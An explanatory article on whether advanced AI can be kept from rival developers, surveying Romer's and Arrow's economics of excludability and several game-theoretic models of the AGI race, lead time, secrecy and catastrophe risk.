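# Non-excludability of AGI: can advanced AI be kept from other developers?

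## What it means to exclude others from advanced AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Several companies are trying to build it, and some researchers expect that a carelessly built AGI could cause a catastrophe. People debating how to prevent such a catastrophe often argue that a single developer's caution achieves little, because others will soon have whatever that developer declines to build or keeps locked away. In economic terms, they treat AGI as a non-excludable good, meaning one that no holder can feasibly keep from others. Whether the label fits depends on which part of AGI a competitor lacks and how long it would need to get that part.

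### Rivalry and excludability

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one party's use of it takes it away from others. It is excludable if its holder can keep others from having it. A good can have both properties, only one, or neither, which gives four kinds of good.

| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: a car | Club good: copy-protected software |
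| **Hard to exclude from** | Common good: a space in a shopping centre's car park | Public good: street lighting |

The economist Paul Romer's 1990 paper *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?* uses a car, a parking space and software to distinguish rivalry from excludability. A car is rival, and whoever has it can easily keep others from using it. A parking space is also rival, since two cars cannot occupy it at once, but guarding it would cost more than the space is worth. Software is nonrival, since any number of people can run the same program at once, but copy protection or copyright can restrict it to those who pay.

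Romer wrote in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) that excludability depends on both technology and law, whereas rivalry follows from a good's physical nature. *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2020), an essay on the political economists Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, adds that they thought of excludability as a matter of degree, and that a new excluding device or a policy reform can change how public a good is. The claim that AGI is non-excludable is therefore partly about current security and law, and better security or a new statute could make it false.

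### Ideas and information

Romer wanted to explain economic growth, which he traced to better instructions for combining raw materials. One of his illustrations is a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on the design of a hard disk drive, then makes 100,000 drives a year in a $10 million factory with 100 workers. To double its output the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers. It does not need a second design. If *A* stands for the non-rival inputs (designs), *X* for the rival ones (factories, workers) and *F* for output, then for any λ greater than 1:

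*F*(*A*, λ*X*) = λ*F*(*A*, *X*), and so *F*(λ*A*, λ*X*) > λ*F*(*A*, *X*).

Multiplying only the rival inputs by λ multiplies output by λ, so also improving the designs multiplies it by more than λ. If competition pushes the price of a drive down to the cost of making one more, revenue covers the factory and wages but not the design. A profit-seeking firm therefore pays for research only if it can, to some extent, keep competitors from using the result. Since firms do pay for research, Romer concluded that technology is a non-rival good that is *partially* excludable.

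The partial exclusion has a definite shape in his model. An inventor with a patent on a widget can stop anyone else from making widgets. The inventor cannot stop someone from studying the patent application and learning from it how to design a "wodget". Romer wrote the growth of the stock of designs as

d*A*/d*t* = δ*H*<sub>A</sub>*A*,

where *H*<sub>A</sub> is the amount of skilled labour in research and δ a productivity constant. The *A* on the right-hand side is everybody's designs, because he gave every researcher free access to the entire stock of knowledge. One firm's discovery thus makes its competitors' researchers more productive at once. That is too strong for AI companies that keep their methods secret, and Romer himself noted that other assumptions about secrecy were possible. With secrecy, the discovery reaches competitors late or in pieces.

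In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) explained why markets handle information badly. A buyer cannot judge what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has acquired it without paying. He can then reproduce it at almost no cost and undercut the seller. The owner is safest keeping the information for his own use, but Arrow noted that using it in production reveals some of it, and that employees who change firms take it with them. Legal protection helps only partly, because it is hard to define in law where one item of information ends and a similar one begins.

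A developer that demonstrates a new AI capability shows its competitors that the capability is within reach and roughly where to look, before they have seen any of its code. Arrow gave a similar example about metals. If tests show that a certain metal resists high heat, an inventor who then examines chemically related metals for the same property is already using the discovery, even if he never works with the first metal.

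### The parts of AGI

An advanced AI system is a bundle of goods that doesn't fit in any single place in the table above. A developer applies training algorithms to a large body of data, using many specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces the weights, which are the numbers learned in training that make up the model. The developer then runs the weights on more chips to answer users' queries. Engineers with experience of such projects build and run the system. AGI would have the same components if developers built it with methods similar to today's.

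| Part | Rival? | How its holder could withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | No; a copy leaves the original intact | Keep the files on guarded servers and sell answers, never the model |
| Algorithmic ideas | No | Publish nothing; bind staff to secrecy |
| Compute (chips, data centres, electricity) | Yes | Refuse to sell or rent it; governments can forbid its export |
| Data | No | Keep private collections private; text on the open web is beyond anyone's control |
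| Practical know-how | Yes, where it consists of people's skill | Retain the people, by pay or contract |
| Access to a running model | Only when demand nears capacity | Accounts, prices, refusals, or no release at all |

Compute is the easiest input to AI to keep from others. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four features that distinguish it from the other inputs: outsiders can detect it, its holder can exclude others from it, regulators can count it, and a few companies control key steps in its supply. Data, algorithms and trained models are intangible and easier to share. The same paper acknowledges that controlling chips has limits, because regulators must keep revising compute thresholds as algorithms and hardware improve, and someone may find a way to make a system much more capable with little compute.

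Compute also limits what stolen weights are worth. Weights resemble the trade secrets in Romer's newspaper examples, such as the process for making Lycra that two former Du Pont employees threatened to reveal unless the company paid $10 million. A thief can copy them without reducing the owner's ability to use them. But using a model requires compute, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports that running models already took up most AI compute by early 2024. The paper adds that, other things equal, larger and better-performing systems need more compute for each answer. A thief with few chips could therefore get only a small amount of work from a stolen AGI.

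Know-how is harder to classify. Romer's example of a rival skill was the ability to add, because teaching a second person takes as much effort as teaching the first, and a person with the skill cannot be in two places at once. He inferred that skills are normally excludable too. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, likewise classes both specialised talent and compute as rival and excludable. This only partly helps a developer that wants to keep a secret, because the employee controls who can use the skill and may resign. Much of what an engineer takes to a new employer also consists of ideas rather than skill in Romer's sense, and both employers then have those ideas.

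Control over access is the part of exclusion that outsiders see. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Private or Public*, describe language models as non-rival up to a congestion point, past which one user's queries slow down another's. They treat excludability as a firm's choice, in which the firm tightens access until the extra immediate profit no longer makes up for the lost growth in users, technology and reputation. The argument is theoretical and the paper's numerical estimates are rough, but it shows that a developer that shuts everyone out of its AI model also shuts out its customers, which discussions of security and secrecy tend to overlook.

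### Use and replication

Excluding others from advanced AI can mean two things. *Exclusion from use* means keeping others from running or querying a given model. *Exclusion from replication* means keeping them from building an equally capable model themselves. Romer's widget patent makes a similar distinction, since it gives the inventor full control over making widgets but none over what others learn from them.

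A developer can keep others from using its models without keeping them from building their own. OpenAI, which launched ChatGPT in 2022, serves its proprietary models through its own systems. It can therefore set a price, refuse a request or close an account, and outsiders cannot run the weights unless they steal them or find a leak. This gives OpenAI almost complete control over who uses its models, but it did not stop Anthropic and Google from training competing models with their own compute and staff. Those two companies now control access to Claude and Gemini in the same way, and a customer refused by one of the three companies can try another.

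A developer can also give up control over who uses a model while keeping secret how it was made. Once it publishes an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download, it can never again stop others from using that model, because it cannot recall the copies. It may still keep its training data and methods to itself. People who download the model can run and adapt it, but this does not teach them how to build its successor. Similarly, a competitor that stole an AGI would have the present model but would still have to work out how to make the next one, unless the stolen model was good enough to help with that, which an AGI by definition might be.

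The claim that caution achieves little depends mostly on whether other developers can build their own AGI. A developer that keeps its AGI on its own servers addresses the risk of that model being misused, but does not prevent a less careful competitor from training another.

### Lead time as a measure

No developer can expect to keep others from replicating its technology forever, and almost no technology is so open that others have it the same day. Excludability therefore depends on how long others need to replicate a capability and how much they must spend. *Lead time* is the time, measured in months, between the first developer (the leader) reaching a capability and a later one (a follower) reaching it. A lead of two weeks would make AGI non-excludable for most practical purposes, while with a lead of five years the leader could do a great deal before anyone caught up.

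Economists have measured other technologies in this way. Edwin Mansfield's 1985 data from 100 American firms indicated that rivals generally knew of a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months and of the detailed workings of a new product or process within about a year. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations instead, and found that the most frequent lag was 3.3 years for science passing between firms and 4.8 years for technology in the same companies. These lags may be much longer partly because Mansfield timed the arrival of information, while a citation shows that someone has used it. A follower in AI has to learn what the leader did and then find the chips and people to do it, and lead time includes both steps.

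Money can shorten that interval, so a figure in months means little without some idea of what the follower spent. There is also a problem of dates. Developers often hold a capability internally before they release it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of the AI race, builds this in by assuming that a firm's internal progress becomes observable only after a deployment lag. The effect on measured lead time is simple to work out:

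observed lead = true lead + (follower's deployment lag − leader's deployment lag).

Suppose a leader reaches some capability in January and releases it in July, while a follower reaches it in September and releases it in October. The true lead is eight months, but the release dates are only three months apart. Comparisons of public models understate the lead when the leader waits longer than the follower to release, and overstate it when the follower waits longer.

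Lead time also does not show why a follower was late or how it caught up. It may have been late because the leader kept its secrets well, or because the follower lacked money or did not try very hard. It may have caught up through a leak or by having the same idea independently. These differences matter for judging whether secrecy works, but they mostly don't matter for estimating how much time a cautious leader has before the next developer catches up.

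### The technology, safety knowledge and harm

Much writing on AI and public goods conflates three things that behave differently. One is the technology itself, the bundle described above, which has some parts that are easy to withhold and others that are hard.

Safety knowledge, meaning knowledge of how to test AI systems and keep them under control, is also non-rival, but its holder often has reason to want it to spread. A developer that discovers how to catch a dangerous fault in training is safer if its competitors catch it too. Arrow remarked that once information exists, the difficulty of keeping it private is an advantage for distributing it well. But it is hard to get anyone to produce enough of a public good like this. Blomquist and colleagues describe the usual free-rider problem, in which each company pays for its own safety measures while everyone benefits, so each has a reason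 to wait for others to do the work.

They also point out that safety knowledge is not cleanly separate from technology, since some safety measures make a system more capable and some require a capable system to carry out. A government that wants to preserve its country's advantage may therefore withhold a safety tool whose release would make everyone safer, including itself.

The harm from a major accident is different again, because nobody can be sure of avoiding it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states competing to build superintelligence. It treats loss of control over the system as a global, irreversible public harm that can outweigh the value of winning safely. Only the largest accidents fit that description. Blomquist and colleagues observe that many present safety problems first appear locally, for instance in the reliability of a particular piece of infrastructure.

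The largest accidents would harm everyone even if the technology were perfectly excludable. A developer with sole possession of AGI, flawless security and no competitor within ten years of it could still lose control of the system, and people who were never allowed to use it would suffer the consequences. A long lead helps only if the developer uses the extra time to be careful.

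## How models of the AI race treat exclusion

Several economists and philosophers have modelled the race to AGI as a game in which each developer decides how fast or how carefully to work while its rivals face the same decision. In most of these games, no developer can stop the others from competing until somebody reaches AGI, but the winner then keeps most or all of the prize, and the losers cannot get it by copying. Together these assumptions give developers a reason to race, because a developer would have no need to hurry if it could keep its rivals out, and little reason to hurry if it expected them to copy its AGI within weeks.

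Both assumptions can hold if a short lead at the end of the race becomes a lasting one, for instance because the first AGI helps its owner extend it. Some authors argue that this would happen, while others assume it in their models' payoffs without arguing for it.

### Skimping on safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the first such models. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and then picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so extra safety slows a team by an equal amount. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's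 AI works, where *e* is the teams' enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

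*s* = μ/(*en*), and a disaster probability of 1 − μ/(*en*),

as long as μ is smaller than *en*; above that, every team chooses full safety. More teams and more enmity both raise the risk. A large μ lowers it, because when skill matters more than corner-cutting, a team gains little by cutting corners.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the outcome depends on the leader's margin Δ over the second team. The second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety level. Its expected payoff would then be about *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. At maximum enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead runs a 70% risk of disaster,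 and a leader that is 1 ahead runs none. The margin Δ is the closest thing in the model to lead time, and the result supports the intuition that a developer can be careful only in proportion to its lead.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, no team can keep another out of the race or slow it down, because the number of teams, *n*, is fixed and capabilities are a matter of luck. The game ends when the first AI appears. Armstrong and colleagues state that they expect the first AI to be very powerful and the advantage of finishing first to be large, but they do not say what prevents a losing team from building its own AI a month later. The payoffs only imply that something does, since they allow for a single winner.

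Enmity also conceals something. A low *e* could mean that the teams are friendly, or it could mean that the losers get to share in the benefits. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, pull the two apart. They add a promise by every developer to give a share τ of any enormous profits to good causes. Losers then get something out of a rival's victory, and the game plays out as if enmity had shrunk by the factor

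(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*e*<sub>wc</sub>),

where *e*<sub>wc</sub> measures how far the causes are from what the firms themselves would want. Take a leader with a margin of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, whose safety level is 0.25. If the firms pledge half the prize and *e*<sub>wc</sub> is 0.4, the factor is 0.625 and the leader's safety rises to 0.40 (arithmetic from their formulas). A prize that leaked to the losers through copying would change the payoffs in a similar way, although the winner would not have agreed to it.

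*Racing to the Precipice* is best known for concluding that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's progress. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster if they know no one's progress and a 67% risk if they know everyone's. For five teams, the risks are 80% and 83%. These figures are also calculated from the paper's formulas. The teams in this model learn how far along their rivals are, but not what methods they used. A developer could reveal its progress and keep its methods secret, or leak its methods and hide its progress, and the later models show that these have very different effects.

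### Who enters the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the number of teams is given. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, ask which teams would choose to compete. They use an all-pay contest, in which every entrant pays and only one wins. If team *i* spends *x*<sub>i</sub> and its rival spends *x*<sub>j</sub>, team *i* wins with probability

*p*<sub>i</sub> = *a*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub>/(*b*<sub>i</sub> + *x*<sub>i</sub> + *x*<sub>j</sub>).

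Here *a*<sub>i</sub> is the best chance of winning that the team's technology allows, and *b*<sub>i</sub> reflects how hard the problem is. The prize is worth 1, each unit of spending costs *c*<sub>i</sub>, and each team tries to maximise its chance of winning without expecting to lose money. A team breaks even when total spending by both teams equals *a*<sub>i</sub>/*c*<sub>i</sub> − *b*<sub>i</sub>, and expects a loss if the total goes higher. The team with the higher break-even total can therefore spend enough to make the other expect a loss.

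Suppose both teams have *c* = 0.1 and *b* = 1, while *a* is 0.5 for one and 0.4 for the other. Their ceilings are 4 and 3. The stronger team spends 4, and the weaker one does not enter. If the stronger team cares about profit instead of victory, it spends only 0.8, and the weaker team enters and spends 2.2. So in this model, exclusion comes from the cost of competing, and it works only against weaker rivals and only when the leader is willing to overspend.

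Naudé and Dimitri explicitly assume that the winner takes all. They describe the first AGI as a potentially world-dominating technology and cite the argument that it could suppress any later AGI. This is a claim about exclusion from replication, with the AGI itself as the means. But they also call AGI a "single best effort" public good, which one country or coalition can supply and which then benefits every country. They propose taxing AGI because the winner would take everything, and having governments procure it because everyone would benefit. Both descriptions could be true of different things, with the winner keeping the profits and every country benefiting from medical discoveries, but their contest model includes only the winner's prize.

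In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) add a budget constraint to the trade-off between speed and safety. Each firm divides limited resources between the two. Spending on speed improves its chance of being first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival. When the same industry resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises.

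They also find a critical market size. Below it, a firm has a positive expected payoff from achieving AGI. Above it, the expected payoff is negative, but firms keep racing. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well take part and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it increases the risk only when the market is above the critical size. With fewer competitors, extra resources reduce the risk because firms also invest more in safety, so rationing compute could increase it.

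According to the UChicago Harris account, the model starts from the assumption that firms see enormous value in being first, so it treats the prize as exclusive. The model also depends on the harm not being exclusive, because a firm that could escape the catastrophe by staying out of the race would have a reason to stay out.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, assumes the strongest exclusion. He sets the second mover's payoff at about zero because he argues that the first country to have AGI would dominate the other militarily and economically. In his model, two players each choose when to deploy. If a catastrophe harms both players equally no matter who caused it, the expected loss lowers the payoffs from deploying and waiting by the same amount, so even a bigger catastrophe does not deter deployment. It does lower the expected value of deployment for the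 world, which enlarges what Tan calls the "suicide region", where players deploy despite a negative expected value.

This result depends on the loser getting nothing, as Tan's remedies show. One is to make whoever deploys an unsafe AGI liable for the damage. The other is to share the prize, and he derives a share for the second mover at which the suicide region disappears. Followers who could copy an AGI cheaply would take some of that share, so his argument is weakest in the case people usually mean when they call AGI non-excludable.

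### The value of a month

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes calendar time, which the models discussed so far do not, so it can be compared with a lead in months. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of *N* labs chooses a share *x* of its compute to use for making models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

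Danger comes from having a powerful model in use and from training a more powerful one whose properties nobody yet knows. Gan writes the hazard, or rate of catastrophe per month, as

λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × (speed of progress)] *e*<sup>−*S*</sup>,

where *F* is capability, *h* and *k* rise with it, and *S* is accumulated safety knowledge. In his calibration a year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by 0.36. Going slowly thus has a benefit, because a lab reaches each level knowing more about safety, and a cost, because it spends more months at each level.

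Let *H*(*x*) be the hazard added up over the whole takeoff, so that the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>. Let *T*(*x*) be the date of arrival, and write τ for the months that a small increase in research saves. Gan defines the value of a month as

*V*(*x*) = *H*′(*x*)/τ(*x*).

*V* is how much cumulative hazard, *H*, a lab avoids by taking one month longer. If *V* is 1%, another month lowers *H* by 0.01. In the calibration, *V* is high when labs race and falls as they slow down, so the question is how far *V* has to fall before a lab stops slowing down.

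That depends on what the lab gains by arriving early. Gan assumes that every surviving lab keeps an enterprise value *B*, and that one lab also wins a prize Π. Future money is worth less at a discount rate of *r* a month. Lab *n*'s payoff is

*U*<sub>n</sub> = exp(−[*H*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *H*(*x*<sub>N</sub>)]/*N*) × *e*<sup>−*rT*(*x*<sub>n</sub>)</sup> × (Π*p*<sub>n</sub> + *B*).

The first factor is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, and each lab contributes one *N*th of the hazard. The last factor contains *p*<sub>n</sub>, the lab's chance of winning the prize. Each month of head start over a rival multiplies the lab's odds against that rival by *e*<sup>κ</sup>. The winner is random regardless of arrival dates when κ is 0, but is almost certainly the first lab to arrive when κ is very large.

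Three stopping conditions follow.

If a common rule sets the same *x* for every lab, they all arrive together, so speed cannot affect who wins. The industry as a whole bears all the extra hazard *H*′ and gains only *r*τ from earlier arrival. It therefore keeps slowing until the two are equal, which happens at *V* = *r*.

If each lab chooses for itself and there is no contest (κ = 0), a lab that speeds up gets the full gain *r*τ from its own earlier arrival but counts only *H*′/*N* of the hazard. Setting these equal gives *V* = *Nr*.

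*Racing.* When κ is above 0, speed also improves the lab's odds. The prize's share of everything at stake is π = Π/(Π + *NB*). When all labs are level, a month saved is worth an extra κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* of a lab's payoff. So *H*′/*N* = *r*τ + κ(*N* − 1)πτ/*N*, and multiplying by *N*/τ gives *V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Gan sets *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The contest term is then 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5% a month, and the racing condition comes to about 8.3%.

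| | Common rule | No contest | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs stop slowing when *V* falls to | *r* = 0.25% a month | *Nr* = 0.75% a month | *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π = 8.3% a month |
| Compute spent on capability research | 0.06% | 0.33% | 50% |
| Takeoff period | 69 months | 55 months | 18 months |
| Probability of catastrophe | 6% | 12% | 75% |

In Gan's model, racing labs accept a month's delay only if it removes 33 times as much hazard as the industry would require under a common rule. Most of the difference seems to come from the contest between labs, since removing it lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. The contest's share is smaller if each lab first has to count all the hazard that its own research adds. That change alone lowers the probability to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39%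 of the original gap. The two effects multiply each other, and Gan gives the average over both orders, about 65%, as a fairer figure for the contest's share.

His model assumes two kinds of exclusion: each lab's findings stay private, and only one lab gets the prize. He states the second assumption from the start, but states the first explicitly only when he is about to relax it. His assumption about the losers is less extreme than Tan's. With these numbers, Π is three times *B*, so a losing lab ends up with a quarter of what the winner has.

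The results depend heavily on κ, which measures how strongly the market rewards a head start. With κ at half its baseline value, racing labs take 29 months and the risk is 49%. With κ doubled, they take about 15 months and the risk is 81%. Adding labs has a similar effect. Two labs take 28 months with a risk of 53%, while four or five put everything they can into capability research and run a risk of 81%. Gan thus agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that fragmentation is dangerous, although each lab in his model brings its own compute, while the labs in their model divide a fixed pool. But he also finds that if each additional lab adds a fixed amount of hazard, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, even though total risk still rises in the cases he computes.

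### Publishing every finding

Gan then asks what would happen if every lab published each capability finding immediately. No lab could exclude another from anything it learned. They would all work from one shared frontier, which would advance according to the average research share *z*, and would all arrive on the same date.

In his Proposition 3, the labs slow down to exactly the pace of the common rule. A lab's payoff becomes *e*<sup>−*H*(*z*)</sup>*e*<sup>−*rT*(*z*)</sup>(*B* + Π/*N*). If it does a little more research, it brings everyone's arrival forward along with its own, so its chance of the prize stays at 1/*N* and there is no contest. Because *z* is an average, one lab's extra effort moves the shared frontier by only 1/*N* as much. This shrinks the lab's gain from earlier arrival and its loss from added hazard in the same proportion, so it weighs *r*τ against the whole of *H*′ and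 stops where *V* = *r*. If the contest were gone but findings were private, it would stop at *V* = *Nr*, because it would keep all the benefit of its own speed but count only 1/*N* of the danger.

Gan's model reverses the usual argument against caution. In the model, labs that can't keep others from using their findings have no reason to rush, and they are as cautious as if a regulator had set their speed. Labs race only if their findings stay private long enough to be worth something.

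Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this ideal. Labs publish after a lag, which gives the publishing lab a head start and brings back part of the contest. Labs also keep some research out of the shared frontier, which gives them a private motive to speed it up. And published findings reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out. An open-weight release falls further short, since the publisher can give away one model and keep its advantage in making the next.

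A more basic difficulty is that somebody has to pay for the research. Proposition 3 assumes that a lab contributes to the shared frontier at no expense, so the contribution matters only through its effect on timing and hazard. Compute in the model doubles every six months no matter what labs earn. Romer's firms, by contrast, paid for research only because they could keep some of the benefit. If free copying greatly reduced investment, AI would advance more slowly, but partly because labs had less money, including for safety research. Delay is worthwhile in this model only because of safety research. Gan reports that without it *V* is negative at every research share in his calibration, so slowing down would only lengthen everyone's exposure.

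### How copying changes the value of a lead

Most real cases lie between perfect secrecy and instant publication, and Gan's formula for the prize allows a rough calculation. Against two rivals that are level with each other, a lab with a lead of *L* months wins with probability

*e*<sup>κ*L*</sup>/(*e*<sup>κ*L*</sup> + 2).

Gan reports that a 12-month lead gives it a 55% chance when κ = 0.075. Applying his formulas gives a 40% chance for a 4-month lead and 33% for no lead.

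Suppose a lab could get 12 months ahead, but its rivals would then copy enough to cut the lead to 4 months. The lab's advantage over an equal chance of winning would fall from 22 percentage points to 7. Since the prize is worth 3*B*, the lead's value would fall from about 0.65*B* to 0.21*B*, ignoring discounting. If getting ahead costs 0.4*B*, the lab would invest if secrecy protected the whole lead, but the prospect of copying would deter it and could prevent the breakthrough.

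Copying also weakens the motive to race. If only a third of each month of lead gained survives copying, the contest term in the racing condition falls from 7.5% to 2.5%, and labs stop slowing at *V* = 3.25% instead of 8.3%. The risk of catastrophe would then fall between two of Gan's results, 33% for labs that stop at 2.75% and 49% for labs that stop at 4.5%. That is at least a third lower than the original 75%. This estimate is too optimistic in one respect, because it treats copying only as a loss for the leader. Copying also moves the followers forward, so several labs would have dangerous models sooner.

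Naudé and Dimitri's contest model leads to a similar conclusion about investment. In it, a tax *t* on the winner's prize lowers a team's ceiling on total spending to (1 − *t*)*a*/*c* − *b*. For a lone team with the numbers used earlier (*a* = 0.5, *c* = 0.1, *b* = 1), a 30% tax cuts spending from 4 to 2.5, and at 80% the team spends nothing. If copying took the same fraction of the winner's prize, it would have the same effect on the team's spending. The parallel is only formal, since a government collects a tax while copiers keep what they take. Naudé and Dimitri recommend the tax because they want less investment in a dangerous AGI.

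They also find, however, that a second prize for a result short of AGI makes teams invest more, because it reduces the chance of ending up with nothing. Whether leakage reduces investment therefore depends on who receives it. Leakage discourages effort if it takes value from the winner, but it may encourage rivals to invest if they can profit from it only by running a serious research programme of their own.

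### One lab slows down

Gan also computes what happens when one lab slows down and the other two respond in their own interest. The argument from non-excludability is usually about this case.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if only one lab slows | Risk if a rule binds all three | Part of the rule's gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
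| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The rivals start at 50%, so they slow down only a little. Even a lab that almost stops its capability research achieves barely a quarter of what a common rule would. A joint promise to hold back would not last, because at the coordinated pace each lab would gain by speeding up again. For the same reason, the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which lets each company set its own speed, would not slow the race in this model.

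The risk still falls from 75% to 57%, mostly because the restrained lab's own frontier, which carries a third of the total hazard in Gan's model, becomes nearly harmless. If the rivals had not reacted at all, the risk would have been about 61% (arithmetic from Gan's figures), so only about 4 points come from rivals slowing down. If the danger in fact depends on the fastest lab, a careful lab that drops out of a close race removes very little of it, and Gan's 27% is too high.

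The models differ on how rivals respond. UChicago Harris reports that in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, competitors slow down when one firm credibly commits to more safety, and all of them can end up better off. For small changes among evenly matched labs, Gan finds that rivals slow down only if Π/*B* is greater than *N*(*N* − 2), where *N* is the number of labs, and speed up if it is less. His baseline of three labs and Π/*B* = 3 is exactly on the boundary. With a fourth lab and the same prize, rivals have an incentive to speed up, but in Gan's calibration four labs are already racing as fast as they can.

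### Hidden progress

A lab's commitment to go slowly is useful only if rivals can see whether the lab is keeping it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, examines this in a game between two firms that can change speed at any moment. Speed 1 is racing and speed 0 is a pause. A safety threshold rises at a steady speed *g* between 0 and 1, and disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is above it. Firms can therefore avoid all risk by "pacing", or advancing together at speed *g*.

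Both firms in this race can earn profit, rather than the winner taking everything, until a disaster ends it. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability (at rate α) and shrinks with its rival's (at the smaller rate β). The paper states these payoffs explicitly but says less about whether a firm can copy its rival's work. A firm's capability is the sum of its own past work, so a follower learns nothing from the leader and has to catch up by its own efforts. In this report's terms, exclusion from replication is complete except through independent work.

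The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", the constant risk that would make racing from the safety threshold as valuable as it is under the actual, changing risk.

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), both firms race, and no equilibrium of the simple kind that depends only on current positions has them pacing forever from level positions at the threshold.
- Between that and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both possible equilibria.
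- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is still an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

For example, with α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between them, both firms would be better off if both paced, except at 0.5, where they are indifferent. Neither can bring this about alone if it expects the other to race regardless.

Greater danger makes firms more careful in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* but not in Tan's model. Tan assumes that the rival will accelerate once the race is under way, so a player cannot lower the risk by waiting. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader sets the frontier, so its pause lowers the risk, and the follower may then pause too. The size of the lead matters because a leader whose rival is about to catch up cannot lower the risk for long by itself.

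The deployment lag mentioned in the previous section lets a firm race in secret. If its internal progress stays hidden for *L* months, it can stop pacing and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival notices. With *g* = 0.5 and a six-month lag, that lead equals three months of progress at racing speed. Pacing survives only if the lag is no longer than some maximum *L*\* when the effective hazard is at or above the lower cutoff and the risk, even at its highest, stays below (1 − *g*)α. Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is low enough, and survives at any lag if the hazard is high enough.

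Fudenberg and Koh recommend that firms let an outside evaluator follow their internal research, so that cheating would quickly become known. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowing a rival's position makes things worse. But in Armstrong's model, teams choose a safety level once and cannot react afterwards, so they can use the information only to judge how much competitive pressure they face. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to a rival's cheating, and the prospect of a response deters it. Their model is more realistic for developers that expect to compete for years.

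A lab can report its progress without becoming easier to copy. For example, an evaluator can confirm how capable an unreleased model is without revealing how the lab trained it. Such reporting makes it harder for a lab to get ahead secretly, whereas publishing methods removes the advantage of getting ahead.

### How much depends on the numbers

Gan describes his calibration as an illustrative scenario, not an estimate of any lab's capabilities or of catastrophe risk. Two of the numbers in his table, the 18 months and the 75%, are inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then chose κ so that racing labs would spend the assumed 50% of their compute on capability research. The model calculates how the same labs would behave under other rules. It does not establish that the race takes 18 months or that racing labs require 8.3% a month.

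The order of the three stopping conditions does not depend on these choices. For any positive *r*, κ and π and at least two labs, *r* < *Nr* < *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π. So if *V* rises with research share, a common rule is slower than separate choices without a contest, which are slower than a race. *V* does not always rise with research share. With a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes 50% research an equilibrium, because each month at a dangerous level of capability is so risky that moving through it quickly has its own advantages. Proposition 3 also follows algebraically if publication is immediate and contribution is costless.

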